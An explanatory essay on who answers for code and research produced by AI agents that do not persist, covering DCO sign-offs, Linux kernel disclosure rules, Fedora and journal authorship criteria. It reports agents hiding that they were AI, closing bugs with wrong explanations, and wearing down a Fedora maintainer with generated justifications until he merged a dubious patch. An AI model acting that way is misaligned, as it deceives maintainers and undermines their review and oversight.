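# Long-term accountability for work produced by AI agents that do not persist

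## Who answers for finished work, and why agents make the question harder

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing a program's files or sending email. Agents now write code and documents and make decisions that people rely on long after the agent has stopped running. Whoever is accountable for a piece of work must later explain it, repair or withdraw it, and bear the consequences if it does harm. For human work, that is usually the maker or the maker's employer. An agent that has finished its task may no longer exist in any form that someone could call back, in which case the duty falls on another party or on nobody.

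Software is the clearest case, because programmers record every change they make. Suppose that in December 2026 an agent speeds up an open-source library for handling dates and times. (A library is code that other programs build on, and open-source means that anyone may read it, use it and propose changes.) The library keeps looking up the same time-zone rules, so the agent adds a cache, which stores the answers for reuse. It saves the change as a commit, an entry in the project's history with an author's name and a short message, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the commit to the official code. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the library, reads the new lines and runs the tests. The tests pass, so she merges the pull request, and the cache goes out to every user with the next release.

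In the autumn of 2029 a government abolishes summer time. The cache has no expiry date, so programs that started before the clocks changed keep applying the old rules. A payroll firm that depends on the library underpays night staff by an hour at the night rate for two months before anyone notices. Who can the project turn to?

Several parties could answer for finished work. The provider is the company that supplied the model or the agent product. The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it goals and access. The submitter is the person under whose name the pull request was opened. The maintainer is the person who accepted it. The users, from the payroll firm to the night staff, never saw the patch. One person often has two of these roles. For example, a developer who starts an agent, reads what it wrote and submits it is both operator and submitter.

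In *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, Apostol reported on an agent with the persona "Kai Gritun" that opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. It got code merged into Nx, a tool for building software, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of automatic code checks, without disclosing that it was an AI. Maintainers who accepted those patches had a name in the project history but knew of no submitter behind it.

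A human contributor can also be mistaken for an agent. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects. One had suspected a contributor of being an agent but, after pressing further, found a person who had written the code the night before. Another redid small bot-written fixes by hand rather than merge them, to avoid giving an agent credit. Doing so also gives each fix a human author whom others can question.

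The maintainer is the most likely to still be there in 2029, because she looks after the library. But she is poorly placed to take on more work. Volunteers maintain the vast majority of open-source software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and they were already struggling to keep up with security reports before agents began adding to them.

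### What people want later

The project and its users want four different things in 2029, and the same party need not supply them all.

The maintainer wants an explanation for the missing expiry date. The agent may have forgotten it, or may have left it out on purpose because some users' machines cannot fetch new rules and would stop working without the old ones. The code looks the same either way, and a maintainer who wrongly assumes it was a mistake and adds a date could break those machines. An explanation depends on knowledge from when the work was made, which has to come from the maker or a good record.

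Everyone wants a repair, which depends much less on the original maker. Any competent programmer with access to the code can give the cache an expiry date and test the result. So can another agent, quite possibly a better one than the agent of 2026. Knowing what happened in the original session would save time, but it isn't necessary.

Correcting or withdrawing work is different from repairing it, because a repaired release does nothing for products that still contain an old one. Somebody also has to announce that three years of releases are faulty, mark them so that no one new installs them, and warn the firms that made calculations with them. This takes authority over the record more than technical skill. In research, withdrawal can happen without any repair, as when a journal retracts a paper with a false result and leaves it to others to find the true one.

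The payroll firm now owes its clients money and wants compensation. For that, it needs a party that has assets or insurance and that a court can order to pay. An agent's perfect memory of the patch would help as evidence, but it would not compensate the firm.

A human contributor who stays in touch can explain the cache, fix it and help with the warning, and an employer may be there to pay. Human contributors also leave and forget, so agents differ from them partly in degree. But people who leave usually remain somewhere, with a name and some memory of what they did, while an agent may have neither a name nor any memory of the work.

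### How an agent can lack continuity

Continuity is what lets others hold a maker accountable for past work. It consists of a lasting identity, memory of the work, and a way to be reached later. Agents can lose continuity in several ways, and how they lose it affects which demands of accountability become harder to meet.

Accountability most commonly breaks at the end of a session, which is a single run of an agent from its first instruction to its last step. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that the usual checks on code depend on an author who stays with the change, so that a reviewer can ask a colleague months later what they did and why. An agent's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask about the change". A transcript may survive, since many agent products keep them, but a maintainer in 2029 starts from the commit, and an ordinary commit doesn't link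 to the transcript. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose signed process records to supply that link. The maintainer also can't recover the reasons by giving an agent the same instruction again, because the agent can take a different path.

Memory is separate from the session, though the two often go together. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "begins with a fresh context window", according to the product's documentation. The context window is the text available to a model while it works. Two kinds of file carry information from one session to the next. People write standing instructions, and Claude writes notes for itself based on its user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic recommends using the instruction files for facts that hold in every session, such as build commands and project conventions, and keeping each file under 200 lines,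 because longer ones take up more context and the model follows them less well. Such files would give a later session the project's conventions for naming functions, but probably not the reason a cache from three years earlier has no expiry date, unless somebody had written it down.

Models go out of service too. By 2029 the provider may have withdrawn the model behind the patch, or the patch may have come from several models. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes Copilot Fusion, a system from the code-hosting company GitHub that picks a model, or a mix of models, for each step of a coding task. Losing the original model matters very little for repair, and less than one might expect for explanation. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not record what happens in a session, so a preserved copy of the 2026 model could only guess at the reasons for the patch.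 Its guess might be closer than another model's, because it has the same tendencies.

The word "agent" can also refer to several things that last for different lengths of time. In *AI Identity*, a survey of ways to identify agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the model, which stays the same until its provider retrains it, from the agent, which is a model set up with particular instructions, a persona and tools, and which lasts for a session or a task. A running instance of that agent is even shorter-lived, and one set-up may run as thousands of instances at the same time. Permission to act on somebody's behalf has a separate lifespan, which ends when the grant does. A product name in a commit's author field does not show which instance did the work, or for whom.

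Such a name can be of little help in finding who was responsible for the work. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) searched a year of commits to 5,682 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history) behind the packages that other software most depends on. GitHub Copilot's agent was the named author of 4,613 commits. That one name covers work across many projects, started by different people for different reasons. The agent also tended to come and go. In isort, a tool that tidies Python code, it made 49 commits in March 2026 and none in the following months. The name will probably still be on GitHub in 2029, but it won't be enough on its own to find the person who was using the agent in March 2026 and may have known the reasons for those 49 commits.

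Compensation suffers most when the human operator abandons the agent's account. An operator can stop paying for the account, forget about it, or never have attached a real name to it. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) relays the case of a developer who had rejected an agent's code and could describe the agent only as one "of unknown ownership". If no one can find the operator, the payroll firm has one fewer party to claim against, and the maintainer loses the person most likely to have a transcript.

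Much of this depends on design. At its 2026 cloud conference, Google presented long-running agents that work through business processes in the background without a person directing them. It also offers a memory service for agents, which TWIML AI's *Google Cloud Next 26 recap* describes as providing long-term context and quick recall of facts about a user. Constantin notes that GitHub lets one agent session move between its app, a code editor, the command line and the web. Operators can give an agent a memory of its past for as long as they keep the service running.

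It is less clear whether that helps the date library. Stored memory sits in the operator's account, which the maintainer cannot consult, and facts about a user are different from reasons for a change. An agent can have one part of continuity without the others. The agent in isort had a lasting name but left no obvious way to learn its reasons. An agent with years of detailed memory in a closed account would have the reasons, but the maintainer could not reach it. A maintainer needs all three parts: a name that leads to somebody, a memory or record of the work, and a reply.

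### How much work is involved

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", as Kainan and Hershman and the trade press reported. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The figure is Google's own, and "AI-generated" may cover anything from a completed line to a whole feature built by an agent alone. The engineers' approval matters as much as the percentage. Google is the operator, submitter and maintainer of its own code, so if one of those changes fails in 2029, a company will be there to fix it, warn its customers and pay. But Google might be unable to explain the change if the engineer who approved it never learned how the agent arrived at it.

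Outside a single company, the roles are more spread out. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the real share is probably higher. These drafts also take somewhat more work to review, since about 87% of them change several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests. However, the count includes proposals that are never merged, and no one needs to answer for those later. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautions that GitHub's totals also don't measure whether the resulting software is useful or good.

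The visible numbers are far smaller for libraries like the one in the example. In Nesbitt's set of critical repositories, the share of commits with an explicit marker of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the growth came from commits that declare an AI tool as a helper, which went from 0.08% to 4.92%. The share with an agent as the author barely changed, from 0.40% to 0.41%. Nesbitt could not count undeclared use, and the search would miss an account like Kai Gritun's, which passed for a person. Still, as far as anyone can see, the typical AI-assisted change to a critical library lists a non-agent account, usually a person's, as its author and credits an AI tool as a helper. The project then has someone to write to in 2029, though that person may not have understood the patch in 2026 or may not remember it.

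People disagree about who should be responsible for finished work. One view is that submitters take full responsibility when they hand in work under their name, whatever tool produced it. Some communities would rather decline contributions whose makers will not come back, so that their maintainers are not left with the upkeep. Others would accept such work if they can trace the agent to a responsible operator through identifiers and records that outlast the session. A legal approach would make the operator or the provider pay for any harm, since they profit from the agent and can insure against its mistakes. The most speculative proposal is that the agent itself could be accountable if its makers gave it a lasting identity, a memory of its work and something to lose.

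## The view that whoever submits the code answers for it

Most prominent open-source projects with written rules about AI let a tool write the code, as long as a named person submits it and answers for it afterwards. Under such a rule, the maintainer of the date library would look up who submitted the cache and write to them, whether they wrote the code themselves or asked an agent for it.

There is a strong case for holding the submitter responsible. An agent can't enter into an agreement, and unlike the submitter, it may be gone before anyone reads the patch. The submitter can also catch mistakes more easily than anyone else, because they know what they wanted from the agent and can test its work before a volunteer spends time reviewing it. If they expect complaints about bad patches to come back to them, they have a reason to test it. The rule works even when a maintainer can't tell whether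 an agent wrote a patch, because the submitter's name is still on it.

Matteo Collina, who sits on the technical steering committee of Node.js (a program for running JavaScript outside web browsers), defended the rule in Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026) after a colleague challenged one of his patches. Over Christmas 2025 he had used Claude Code to build a virtual file system of almost 19,000 lines. The agent did the repetitive coding, the tests and the documentation. Collina designed the architecture and, by his account, checked every line. He compares the agent to his grandmother's pasta machine, which never made anyone doubt that the pasta was hers. He writes that any bug in the code is his responsibility and that, if there is a licensing problem, he is the one who certified that the code complied. Of these two commitments, the document he signed contains only the one about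 licensing.

### What a sign-off certifies

That document is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that Linux developers introduced in 2004, while the software company SCO was in court claiming that Linux contained its code. A contributor accepts the DCO by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address to the commit message. The contributor certifies that at least one of the DCO's first three clauses, (a) to (c), is true, and always agrees to the fourth, (d).

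Under clause (a), which covers original work, the contributor certifies that they created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the project's licence. "In part" leaves room for a tool's share, though it is unclear how small the human part may be. Someone who typed one sentence to an agent and changed nothing in the result would have a weak claim to have created even part of it. Collina cites an analysis by Chris Wright, chief technology officer of the software company Red Hat, and the lawyer Richard Fontana, who argue that nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. Developers have always signed off routine code that copyright may not protect.

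Under clause (b), a contributor whose work builds on earlier work certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, the earlier work has a suitable open-source licence that lets them submit a modified version. A model learns from code under many different licences and sometimes reproduces pieces of it, so it is hard for a contributor to know what a patch is based on. Collina's colleague had this kind of problem in mind when he argued that calling the agent a tool doesn't help, because the ordinary command for copying files is a tool too, and nobody may use it to copy code under an incompatible licence into Node.js. The OpenJS Foundation, the legal body behind Node.js, consulted lawyers and concluded that contributors can sign the DCO for AI-assisted work. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" protects an honest contributor, but it doesn't make the code safe to distribute.

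Clause (c) lets someone pass on a patch unchanged if they received it directly from another person who certified it. Maintainers rely on this when they forward patches and add their own sign-off. An agent isn't a person and can't certify anything, so a human has to certify its patch under (a) or (b) before anyone else can pass it on under (c).

Under clause (d), the contributor agrees that the contribution is public and that the project may keep a record of it indefinitely, including the contributor's name and sign-off. This is the only clause about the long term, and it does not commit the contributor to being available in 2029, when their name will still be in the history.

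The four clauses don't cover whether the code works, whether the contributor understands it, or whether they will fix it, so a developer can comply fully with the certificate and then ignore all further email from the project.

### What the Linux kernel asks for

The developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have added to the duties in the DCO. Under their document *AI Coding Assistants*, agents must not add sign-off lines, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all the generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The document does not define full responsibility or give it a time limit.

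They do give agents a procedure for fixing bugs. The agent should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, describe both in a detailed commit message, and leave a human to send the result. They advise having the agent write the fix in the same session where it found the bug, because the fix tends to be better while the agent's reasoning is still in the context window. Anyone who revises that fix years later will lack this advantage.

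Until October 2026 contributors also had to disclose their tools. The Linux 7.0 edition of *AI Coding Assistants* asked for an "Assisted-by" tag with the name of the agent and the version of the model. Suppose the date library had copied the kernel's rules as they stood then. The commit that added the cache might look like this (the people are invented):

```
commit 7c1e94b2
Author: Daniel Okafor <daniel@ferryline.example>
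Date:   Wed Dec 2 2026

    timezone: keep rules in memory after first lookup

    Converting a long list of dates reads the same
    time-zone rules again for every entry. Store them
    after the first read instead.

    Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6
    Signed-off-by: Daniel Okafor <daniel@ferryline.example>
    Signed-off-by: Ines Moreau <ines@datelib.example>
```

The commit number lets an investigator in 2029 see which lines changed and which releases contain them, so the project can tell users which versions have the fault. The author line gives a person to write to, though a work address often stops working when its owner changes jobs. Git, the program that stores the history, also accepts any name a user types there, so the line alone doesn't prove that Okafor had anything to do with the patch. The date helps narrow down which transcripts to look for, if anyone kept them.

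The description gives the reason for the cache but doesn't mention an expiry date, so the investigator still can't tell whether somebody left it out on purpose. One more sentence would have settled this, but only someone who had noticed the choice could have written it.

The investigator learns from the Assisted-by line which agent and model Okafor used. If the model turned out to omit expiry dates often, the project could search its history for other commits with the same tag. The line does not record the session, Okafor's instructions or how much of the patch the model wrote.

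By signing off, Okafor certified that he had the right to submit the code. Under the kernel's rules, his sign-off also means that he reviewed the patch and took responsibility for it. Moreau's sign-off shows that the patch reached the library through her as maintainer. If Okafor has disappeared, she is the next person to ask.

### Why the kernel dropped its disclosure tag

In practice, Assisted-by tags were often less informative. In a discussion of *checkpatch*, the script that checks kernel patches for formatting mistakes, a developer listed the tags in use in March 2026. One contributor had given the agent's name as "unnamed". Another had written only "gkh_clanker_2000", which does not identify a known agent or model.

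By July several developers wanted to change the rule. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, complained that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies and that most people outside the core group didn't disclose their use of AI. He proposed a plain "Assisted-by: LLM" tag instead. Corbet (2026) reposted Brauner's patch for wider comment and noted that at least one maintainer already removed the tags before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested in reply that contributors list what they had used the model for, such as design, code or tests. That would probably help someone investigating a fault later more than the model's name would, since a model that only wrote tests is unlikely to have caused it.

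Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed deleting the requirement because the data was unreliable and nobody had explained what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected in the *Documentation* thread that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas, but he had changed his mind by October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the version of Linux then under development had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. At their summit in Prague on 8 October, maintainers decided to remove the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), and the documentation no longer includes it.

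Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. At the summit, they suggested putting this in the cover letter, the introductory email for a set of patches, which does not become part of the commit. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects turn up later, nobody will readily be able to tell whether they came from generated code. The objection is partly right. The kernel's mailing lists have public archives, so a patient investigator could find the cover letter, but would have to look outside the code's history and hope that the contributor had been honest. But with about 90% of commits untagged and many contributors ignoring the rule, the lack of a tag never showed that a human had written the code. The investigator loses an incomplete list of AI-assisted commits but still has the sign-off, which identifies a person.

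Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks that the choice of tool doesn't matter and that he can expect developers to "understand what they are doing". In the same month he posted ten patches of his own. Slashdot reports that Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction. Reviewers found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations finish. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. So a submitter can sometimes answer for code by finding someone competent to take it over, though this is easier for Torvalds than for most people.

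### How other projects apply the rule

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, had already kept AI out of its commit messages. According to its *Open source maintainership in the age of AI*, the project asks contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request's description but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line. The project wants a human to be accountable, so that if something breaks, someone understands why and can fix it. An automatic check supports the ban on AI co-authors. Everyone listed as an author must have signed a contributor licence agreement, which an agent can't do, so a pull request that lists one fails the check. One kernel developer pointed to this policy in the *coding-assistants* debate and likewise wanted AI use disclosed somewhere outside the permanent history.

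Kubernetes also comes closer than the DCO to requiring contributors to maintain their code. Contributors must know why their code works and be able to maintain it, and reviewers close the pull request if the contributor can't explain it personally. Collina wants Node.js to ask something similar, including whether the contributor could maintain the code a year from now. But reviewers can only ask this before they merge the code, and a contributor who shows in 2026 that they could maintain it may still choose not to in 2029.

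Fedora, a version of Linux, approved a policy in 2025 that makes the human contributor fully accountable and asks for openness about AI, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. How much AI use a contributor should disclose is a matter of judgement. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a participant in the forum of LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, praised Fedora's threshold of "significant assistance". They wondered whether, without some threshold, contributors would have to mention that a search engine had summarised a page of the Python manual for them.

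*To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compares the AI rules of 67 open-source projects as they stood in February 2026 and sorts the projects by main approach. Forty admit AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosure and full human accountability. Thirteen hold all contributions to the same standards, with or without AI, and fourteen prohibit AI-assisted work. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on Kubernetes, has special conditions for AI and forbids contributors to answer a reviewer with "The AI generated it". The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, apply the same obligations to everyone and make contributors responsible for keeping out unlicensed code. The kernel has moved closer to curl's approach by dropping its tag. Two of the researchers sorted the projects independently, and they disagreed mostly about whether a project set special conditions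 for AI or held all contributions to the same standards. This difference hardly matters for later accountability, because both kinds of project expect the submitter to answer for the code.

Some projects also ask submitters for evidence that they checked the code. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors who change what the code does to paste in logs from tests run on their own machines. These logs are useful because they show that the tests were run, but an agent can run tests and paste logs too.

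Yang and colleagues point out that their counts don't show how common these rules are in open source generally. They started with the 800 most-starred GitHub repositories, removed those that weren't software, and found explicit AI rules in only 37 projects. They found the other 30 by following links from those 37. Most popular projects therefore probably had no written AI rule in early 2026. In those projects, submitters answered for an agent's code to whatever extent they had always answered for their own.

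### The Fedora incident

In the spring of 2026, an AI agent got code into Fedora's installer with no person evidently behind it. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, described the case in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026). In April, odd changes began to appear on Fedora's bug tracker from the account of a contributor whose activity there dated to at least 2016. Dozens of bugs were assigned to that account, although its owner could not fix them. The agent closed other bugs with comments that only restated the original report, or sounded plausible but were wrong.

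The agent also sent patches to other projects, including Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. It described one as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the patch preserved a start-up option that seemed unrelated to the bug. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with generated justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged the patch.

Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, raised the alarm on 27 May. The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his login details and that he wasn't behind the agent. Williamson had doubts about this too, because the emails didn't sound like the man's earlier messages and the GitHub account he gave as his own was an hour old. LWN could not establish who was running the agent or why, and Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious. Two related patches had already gone out in Anaconda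 45.5 on 26 May. The maintainers removed them in version 45.6 a week later, according to The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora*.

The Anaconda patch carried a name with ten years of history on Fedora's bug tracker, but the name was no help when the project needed somebody to answer for the code. The agent's explanations were worthless, and the person whose name it was denied any part in them. GitHub now shows the account that submitted the patch as "ghost", its label for deleted users, so it is hard or impossible to reconstruct everything the agent did there. The people on the receiving end had to answer for the work instead. Williamson went through the account's activity on the bug tracker and warned other projects, and Anaconda's maintainers removed the code.

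It's FOSS concludes that Fedora's policy could not apply because the agent used a stolen account. That is true if the account was stolen, but the weakness isn't specific to agents. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, compared the case to the attack on XZ, a compression tool, in which a contributor spent about two years gaining trust before planting a back door. With an agent, gaining trust over a long period takes little effort. The Context points out that an agent could build trust in dozens of projects at once, while the number of people available to review its patches stays the same.

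### What holds submitters to their word

No project in these examples can compel submitters to return and fix their code, so defenders of the rule rely heavily on reputation. In the kernel's *coding-assistants* debate, one developer pointed out that nobody can prove that a contributor used AI, so a disclosure rule mainly penalises honest contributors. Another replied that kernel development runs on trust, and that maintainers will raise the bar for contributors who deceive them. The same pressure should work on people who abandon their patches, since a maintainer who has had to fix someone's abandoned patch will be slower to merge their next contribution. Some projects go further. According to Yang and colleagues, pandas, a data analysis library, may ban people who repeatedly break its guidelines, and curl bans anyone who submits a made-up security report.

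Reputation is a good way to hold people accountable when they want to keep contributing. Collina would lose a great deal if he walked away from 19,000 lines of Node.js. Someone who submits one patch to improve their CV would lose very little, and someone with a disposable account would lose nothing. In the Fedora case, the only reputation at stake belonged to the account's owner, who may have been a victim.

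Defenders also reply that nobody has proposed a better place to put responsibility. A ban on AI also depends on contributors being honest about what they used, and it would not have stopped the Fedora patches, which were submitted under a person's name. Even a system that traces agents must eventually lead to a person or an organisation. If the named person may not actually be behind the submission, projects can check more carefully that they are. The incident restarted an argument among Fedora's developers about whether to require two-factor login for contributors. They had discussed this after the XZ attack, but then only recommended it for some packagers.

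Maintainers can also talk to contributors to judge whether they can defend their patches. The Context describes a maintainer who bans AI-assisted work and does this at length with each contributor, though he admits he has time for it only while contributions are few. Kubernetes reviewers apply a similar test when they ask contributors to explain their changes personally. A written explanation is a weak test of whether a person is behind the patch, however, because the Fedora agent got its patch merged by defending it in writing.

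## Authorship and signing rules for papers and legal filings

Medical journals require every author to agree, before publication, to help settle any question that later comes up about the paper. The DCO has no such requirement. Journals introduced this rule long before AI agents could do research, because some human authors had avoided responsibility for papers with their names on them.

### How authors came to answer for the whole paper

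In two cases from the 1980s, the medical researchers John Darsee and Robert Slutsky published many fraudulent papers. Some of the listed authors had done little or none of the research and were named as a favour, a practice known as gift authorship. According to *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?*, some of them happily took the credit but disowned the papers when questions came up.

Rennie, Yank and Emanuel (1997), in *When Authorship Fails*, argued that the idea of an author no longer suited research. It worked for papers with one author, but as teams grew and their members specialised, readers couldn't tell who had done what. They proposed replacing authors with a list of contributors and what each had done. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who vouch for the integrity of the entire work. If the statistics turned out to be wrong, a reader could see who had done them,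 and could go to a guarantor if that person had moved on. Such a list could also record what an agent did, with a human as guarantor, although Rennie and colleagues expected every contributor to accept responsibility as well as credit.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, kept the word "author" but came to encourage journals to publish what each author contributed. For years it asked authors to take public responsibility only for "appropriate portions of the content", which is much less than a guarantor promises. BioMed Central, a publisher, quoted this older wording when it announced the change.

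That left room for an excuse. ICMJE (2013) explained that some authors, when editors asked them about possible misconduct, had replied that they hadn't worked on that part and that the editors should "ask someone else". It therefore added a fourth criterion to the existing three. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must now meet all of these:

1. They contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
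2. They drafted the paper or reviewed its content critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

The fourth criterion lets authors rely on colleagues for answers they can't give themselves. ICMJE gives the example of a clinician who helped design a study and treated its patients. She may not be able to check the statistics, but she must trust the colleague who did them and make sure any question about them is resolved. In effect, this makes every author a guarantor, which gives a paper with six authors some protection years later. If one disappears, the other five have made the same promise.

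### Why an AI agent can't be an author

An agent can do much of what the first two criteria describe, such as analysing data and drafting text, but it fails the fourth. ICMJE tells journals not to accept chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. An agent arguably fails the third criterion as well. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) treats approval of the final version as a form of consent, which requires the ability to make informed choices based on one's own values.

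Neither reason depends on how long the agent lasts. An agent that remembered every experiment and still answered email in 2029 would not qualify unless it could also be morally responsible for its work. An agent that ends with its session has a more basic problem, because it won't be there to keep the promise.

ICMJE first ruled out AI authors in 2023, and in January 2026 it added a full section on AI to its recommendations. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans responsible for checking anything AI helped to produce, and for finding and citing the sources behind it. Authors have to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says they should do this in both the cover letter and the paper, and that hiding it may count as misconduct in some circumstances. The Linux kernel's maintainers moved in the opposite direction nine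 months later, when they took disclosure out of the permanent record. Medical editors may run into the same problem as the maintainers, however, as ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked.

ICMJE (2026) also began recommending in January that all authors be able to review the data behind the results, and editors may ask which of them had access. This change isn't about AI, but it may be more useful to anyone who investigates a paper later. An author who can open the data in 2029 can look into a problem even if a colleague or an agent did the original analysis.

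FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, adopted the same rule after trying a stricter one. It banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may use such text in 2027 papers if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work.

### What scientists owe when an agent did the research

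Resnik and colleagues, in *Frontiers in Genetics*, consider agents that might plan a study, direct other agents and robots to run it, analyse the results and write the paper. They conclude that scientists who use these agents have three duties.

Scientists' first duty is to oversee the agent as they would a graduate student or junior researcher, expecting mistakes and giving criticism at each stage. Their second duty is to disclose what the agent did, along with its name, model and version.

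The third duty begins after publication. Scientists must answer questions about how to reproduce the work, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if needed, and respond to accusations of misconduct, including when the agent invented data. Resnik and colleagues admit that this may seem harsh, since the head of a laboratory usually isn't held fully responsible for a student's misdeeds, but they argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible. They also point out that US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness, even without intent, and they think that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. The line between recklessness and ordinary carelessness is not yet clear here, and they acknowledge that such a case would be unprecedented.

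If the agent did nearly everything and the scientist only read and approved the paper, the paper has no eligible author under these criteria, because the scientist hasn't made a substantial contribution and the agent can't be accountable. Some have proposed naming the agent as the author and thanking the human in the acknowledgements. Resnik and colleagues would rather have the human do more, preferably from the start, or at least by auditing the data or repeating an experiment before publication.

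Following their answer would take time, and some of the work would be done only so that somebody qualifies as an author. But a scientist who has repeated the key experiment has first-hand knowledge of it and can explain it to a critic three years later, which someone who only approved the draft probably couldn't do.

### Human authors who can't answer either

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that an AI can't answer for a paper, but argues that many human co-authors fail this standard for authorship too. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis. In large medical collaborations, there may be nobody who grasps both the overall argument and how each part of the work was done. Some scientific models have developed over so many years that nobody can reconstruct why they are built as they are.

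Levy sees three options. Journals could drop accountability as a requirement, in which case some AIs should already count as authors. They could enforce it strictly and move many humans into a lesser category, though some papers would then have no authors. Or they could make each author accountable only for their own contribution, which he considers the smallest change from current practice. This last option still excludes AI, but it leaves nobody accountable for analysis done by an agent. If that analysis were faulty, each human could truthfully say that the faulty part wasn't theirs, as authors did before 2013.

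Levy also considers a weaker reading of the fourth criterion, under which authors only have to make sure that somebody investigates. He objects that a research coordinator with no part in the science could do this just as well. That is a good reason to doubt that we can use accountability to decide who deserves credit for a paper. The objection matters less to someone with a question in 2029, who would be glad of a coordinator with access to the data who could get it resolved. The weaker reading is also closer to ICMJE's example of the clinician and the statistician. Editors disagree about how well the criteria fit real research, and the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* describes them as "not always practical".

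Authors can also become unavailable when they change jobs, lose interest or die. Journals rely first on the corresponding author, who handles communication about the paper. ICMJE expects this person to stay available after publication to respond to criticism and requests for data, and sets no end date. It also recommends that editors copy their messages to all listed authors, so that getting an answer doesn't depend on a single email address.

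An author who dies before the paper is finished can't approve the final version or agree to be accountable for it. Some journals list such authors anyway and try to get the family's consent. The family can agree to the credit but is unlikely to know why, for example, the author left three patients out of the analysis. An editor has to ask the surviving authors or look for the answer in the data, and if the paper had only one author, there may be nobody left who knows.

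The journal can still correct the record if a paper's authors are dead or won't cooperate. Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, leave the final decision about a retraction to the editor, who can retract a paper even if its authors object. But the editor needs evidence that the results are unreliable, which can be hard to get if the only person with the data has gone.

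A human name on a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain the work later. Journals can plan for an author's absence by having several people promise to answer for the work, but they can't ask an agent for that promise. This makes it more important that at least one human understood the agent's part when the work was done.

### Asking authors to show that they understand the work

Until recently, few journals or conferences checked whether authors understood their papers, because writing a paper usually required understanding it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assumes this. *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

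STOC introduced anonymous submission in 2023 and has ended it for its 2027 conference, partly because authors "should be willing to stand behind their work". It posts submissions publicly and limits each person to five. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must be one of the listed authors and be visible in the video. The speaker may use AI to prepare slides, but not to generate the presentation. If no video arrives by the deadline, the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

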